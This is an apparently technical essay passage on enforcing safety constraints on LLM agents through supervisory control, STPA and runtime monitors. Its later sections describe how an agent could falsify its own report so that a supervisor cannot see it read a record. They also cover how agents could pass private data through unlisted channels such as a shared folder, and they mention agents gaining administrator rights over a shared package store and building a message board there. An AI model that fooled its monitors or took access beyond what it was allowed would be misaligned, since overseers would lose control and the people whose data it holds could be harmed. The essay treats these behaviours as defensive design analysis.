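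*Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems* (Masopust, 2026) describes a second condition, which applies when two histories look alike and the simplified model allows the same controllable step after both. In the full system, each history must be able to reach that step through omitted events that also look alike. The condition fails if, for example, one kind of message always passes through a visible approval, another never does, and the summary leaves out approvals. The lower layer can then distinguish the two before the message is sent, but the summary represents them as the same case.

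The second condition is fairly easy to check. Masopust proves that a program can do it in polynomial time if the model is deterministic, meaning that each event leads to only one next state. But Miao and colleagues prove that no program can check the first condition, observation consistency, for every possible system, even if the systems have only five kinds of event.

They also identify a class of systems for which a program can always find the answer, though it may need a lot of computing. In these systems, every cycle of events includes at least one event that the controller can observe and that also appears in the simplified model. An agent that retries a failed command indefinitely without reporting would break this rule. A company could require a checkpoint in every round of retries and include the checkpoints in the summary. The condition would then be checkable, but the check might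 still show that the summary omits too much.

None of this work on consistency concerns AI agents. The agents in Masopust's "multi-agent" systems are identical components of a machine model. The results are useful to a company mainly for checking whether each summary merges two situations that a controller might ever need to treat differently.

### Turning hazards into rules that software enforces

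Several groups have tried to derive rules for AI agents that software can enforce. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) begins by applying STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

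The analysis starts with what the people involved value, such as privacy, and works towards rules about the agent's tools. One rule is that an email must not contain information that is private to somebody other than the recipient. Another is that every attendee must get an email after each change to an event. Software outside the agent would sort each action into one of four groups: blocked, required, allowed, or allowed after the user confirms.

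The software needs labels to apply these rules. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling every tool with what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. The software can then stop data labelled private from reaching a tool that sends it outside, and ask the user when the label is "unsure". These labels serve the same purpose as the extra field in the "task done" report.

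They tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent. Without the rules, an automatic search quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none up to the limited length it searched, and harmless sequences were still possible. They had not yet built the software for a real agent. The result also depends on correct labels. At the appointment company, the outdated policy would have labelled three real customers as invented, and the rule would have let them through.

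Gu and Zhu's program goes further towards enforcement. It represents each approval as a mark that an action uses up, so an agent can't use one approval for two software releases. If A is the number of approvals so far, R the number of releases, and the company starts with no unused approvals, the program guarantees that

A − R ≥ 0

at every moment, whatever the agent proposes. The program can enforce this rule by keeping a count, without listing every possible state of the system.

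Their analysis of an agent that releases software also led to a design change. An incident may lead the company to freeze releases after a rollout has started. If the rollout is a single step, nothing can then stop the new version from going live, so the company has to split it into two steps so that the program can refuse the second. This example of the controllability condition shows that a constraint can fail even when the controller gets all the feedback it needs.

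A refusal is also feedback to the agent, which may try again. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, the agent can go straight to its goal or take a detour, during which it may propose a forbidden action. Suppose it proposes the detour half the time and, once there, the forbidden action nine times in ten. If a program refuses only the forbidden action, the agent needs six model calls on average to finish the task, compared with two if the program also refuses the detour. The calculation assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next, which may not be true of a real agent.

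Gu and Zhu's proof carries over to a real system only under four assumptions: the program's records are right at the start, they stay in step with the real system, the list of forbidden states is complete, and nothing bypasses the program. They give an example of how each could fail. The records might start with an approval that nobody gave, or the program might mistake a command to delete the live database for one to delete a test copy. The list might omit a leaked credential, or an agent might start a release directly from a command line. An incident that nobody reports would also bypass the program. Gu and Zhu think errors are most likely in the part that translates the agent's text into a known action.

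When a rule is broken, it helps to know whether the agent or its environment was at fault. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. The monitor gives a separate verdict on each and can stop the agent at the first violation. A contract for the invoice task might include the assumption that the test database holds only invented customers. But the monitor has access only to the tool calls, so it could not have checked that assumption unless a call revealed whether the customers were real.

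### Applying STPA to the analysis tool

People increasingly use language models for hazard analysis, so a faulty tool could leave gaps in the specification. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* addresses this risk with Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool that applies STPA to itself.

The tool is structured like Thomas's procedure. The language model first proposes losses, hazards and controllers. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. For each entry, the model must describe an unsafe case or explain why none applies, so it can't skip a combination by accident.

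The list is therefore complete only for the controllers and actions that the model has proposed. In one set of tests, a model also returned eight incomplete answers, which the software recorded as "not applicable" while keeping a trace for later inspection. That default is risky because a reader may mistake a missing answer for a considered one, so "no answer" would be a safer entry.

The analysis produced eight rules for the software around the model, based on hazards it found in the tool, such as unlogged model calls. Another 21 rules govern the analysis. Each of the 29 rules corresponds to a specific place in the code. One check rejects constraints that contain vague words such as "timely". The same check would be useful for the delay column of a feedback specification.

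The researchers tested the rules on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented safety standards. With the 21 rules in the model's instructions, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe results rose from 10% to 80%. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Adding the eight rules about machinery didn't improve the score, but the test didn't use the functions those rules govern.

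The researchers also checked whether models would arrive at the eight rules by analysing the tool's description. Two strong models together covered all eight, and two weaker ones covered three. This evidence is limited because a program scored coverage by searching for keywords, and the models had the rules in their instructions. In a later comparison, the weaker pair covered six of the eight with no rules in the instructions and three with the full set. An earlier run had suggested the opposite, but the researchers report that it did not replicate.

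Together, the tests support using software to force a model through every combination and giving it specific instructions rather than general ones. They don't show that the resulting hazard analysis is complete or correct.

### Constraints that no field can express

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the rules a company might want to enforce into four classes. Some depend only on the current action, such as a ban on deleting files. Others depend on earlier actions, such as a rule that an agent may pay only payees already on record. A third class adds time limits. Rules in the fourth class depend on the meaning of free text, so monitors that check the structure of an agent's actions can't enforce them.

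The constraint that no customer record leaves the company belongs partly to this last class. A worker could write that "the dentist opposite the station is three months behind on payments". The sentence matches no row in the database, but many readers would know who the dentist was. Gu and Zhu exclude such leaks from their guarantee, because the agent has used a permitted action and the harm is in the text.

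The company could add a field for whether a message reveals anything about a customer, but a person or a model would have to judge each message. If that judgement were wrong, a supervising agent could follow the field perfectly and still release a harmful message.

A stricter rule about actions can sometimes replace a rule about meaning. The rule "No message after reading a customer record" is easy to check and prevents the worker from passing on what it has just read. It also blocks harmless messages, perhaps four of the five in the earlier example. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often workers need to send a message after reading a record.

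Some duties are also hard to specify because a field can't record how well they were done. A field can record that a worker tested the complete program, but the person or agent responsible for safety still has to judge whether the test was a good one.

### Agents that can alter the sensor

The observability theorem assumes that the same history always looks the same to the supervisor. This fails if the worker can change its own report. After reading a customer record, the worker could report either "record read" or "no record read". The second report looks exactly like one from an innocent task, so the supervisor again cannot tell whether a record was read.

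Control engineers have begun to study this problem. Miao and colleagues describe their earlier work, which replaces the single observation with a set of possible ones to cover delays, lost messages and attacks on sensors. *CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2026) is devoted to observability under attack. Gu and Zhu consider a different attacker, who manipulates what the agent proposes but can't alter the program's records.

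A second source helps if the worker can alter only one. Suppose the gateway checks both the database log and a separate record of network traffic, and holds a message if either shows that the worker has read a record. If the worker hides the read in one source, the other still shows it. If the worker fakes a read, it only holds up its own message. This rule may block some harmless messages, but it doesn't release a forbidden one.

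Two sources aren't independent if one login controls both, or if an agent gains administrator rights over the service that stores them. OpenAI's agents gained such rights over the package store they shared. The independence column in the specification should state who can write to each source, and somebody should test this with the worker's actual login. A fixed report format doesn't help here, because a false value can still fit the format.

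### Channels that nobody listed

The set L in the theorem has to include every history that could occur. An unlisted channel makes L too small, so a proof about L may not hold for the real system. Suppose one worker reads a customer record and saves part of it in a shared folder. A second worker, which has never opened the database, picks up the file and tries to send it out. The log correctly shows that the second worker read no customer record, so the gateway releases the message.

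The company can fix this by having labels follow the data. Doshi and colleagues include such a rule, under which information derived from private information is at least as private. The gateway would label the file private when the first worker saves it and hold the second worker's message. But this works only if the gateway has a record of the folder. The message board that OpenAI's agents built inside a package store would probably not have been listed in anyone's table.

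Gu and Zhu's program stops approving actions and alerts a person if it observes an event that doesn't fit its model. This could reveal that the model has become wrong, but an event that the program never observes can't trigger this response.

Agents could also look for what the feedback specification leaves out. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies office software in which the response to an action may not mention its side effects. Its system compares what an agent expected with what happened, proposes a hidden rule that would explain the difference, and tests the rule before recording it. On a benchmark of office tasks, the system raised the rate of safe completion by 5 to 15 percentage points over the best competing method. A similar process could find some variables missing from a feedback specification,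 but only when there is a visible discrepancy to start from.

A company can also test for unlisted channels. It could add an invented customer with an unusual name to one worker's data, then search the other workers' transcripts and all outgoing messages for that name. Finding the name would prove that a channel exists, but a failed search would be weaker evidence that none does, because the workers may have had no reason to pass the name on.

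### Specifications that go out of date

A feedback specification describes the system as it was when somebody wrote it, so it can become wrong, just as a process model can. For example, a new tool might add a way to send messages, or a new model might start using a folder that the old one ignored. Every row of the specification therefore needs an owner and a date by which the owner must confirm it, to avoid the unnoticed drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

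Software can detect some of the changes. Constitutional Meta-STPA stores a digital fingerprint of the system description and of its own rules with each analysis, so anyone can later check whether either file has changed. The appointment company could fingerprint its list of tools and permissions in the same way, and stop assigning tasks if the list no longer matches the one its analysts used. But fingerprints would not have revealed that the engineer had refilled the test database, because that changed neither the list nor the policy, which still described the data as invented.

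Only the query in the first row of the table would have detected that change, and the query can go out of date too. If the company renames a column in the live database, for example, the query may find no matches and report that every customer is invented. Somebody should regularly add a made-up customer to both databases and check that the supervising agent's next assignment waits.

The company could also tie the specification to the change by having the test database reject new data until the engineer labels it as real or invented, with "real" as the default. An engineer in a hurry would leave the default in place, and the supervising agent would then hold the invoice task until someone had looked at the data.
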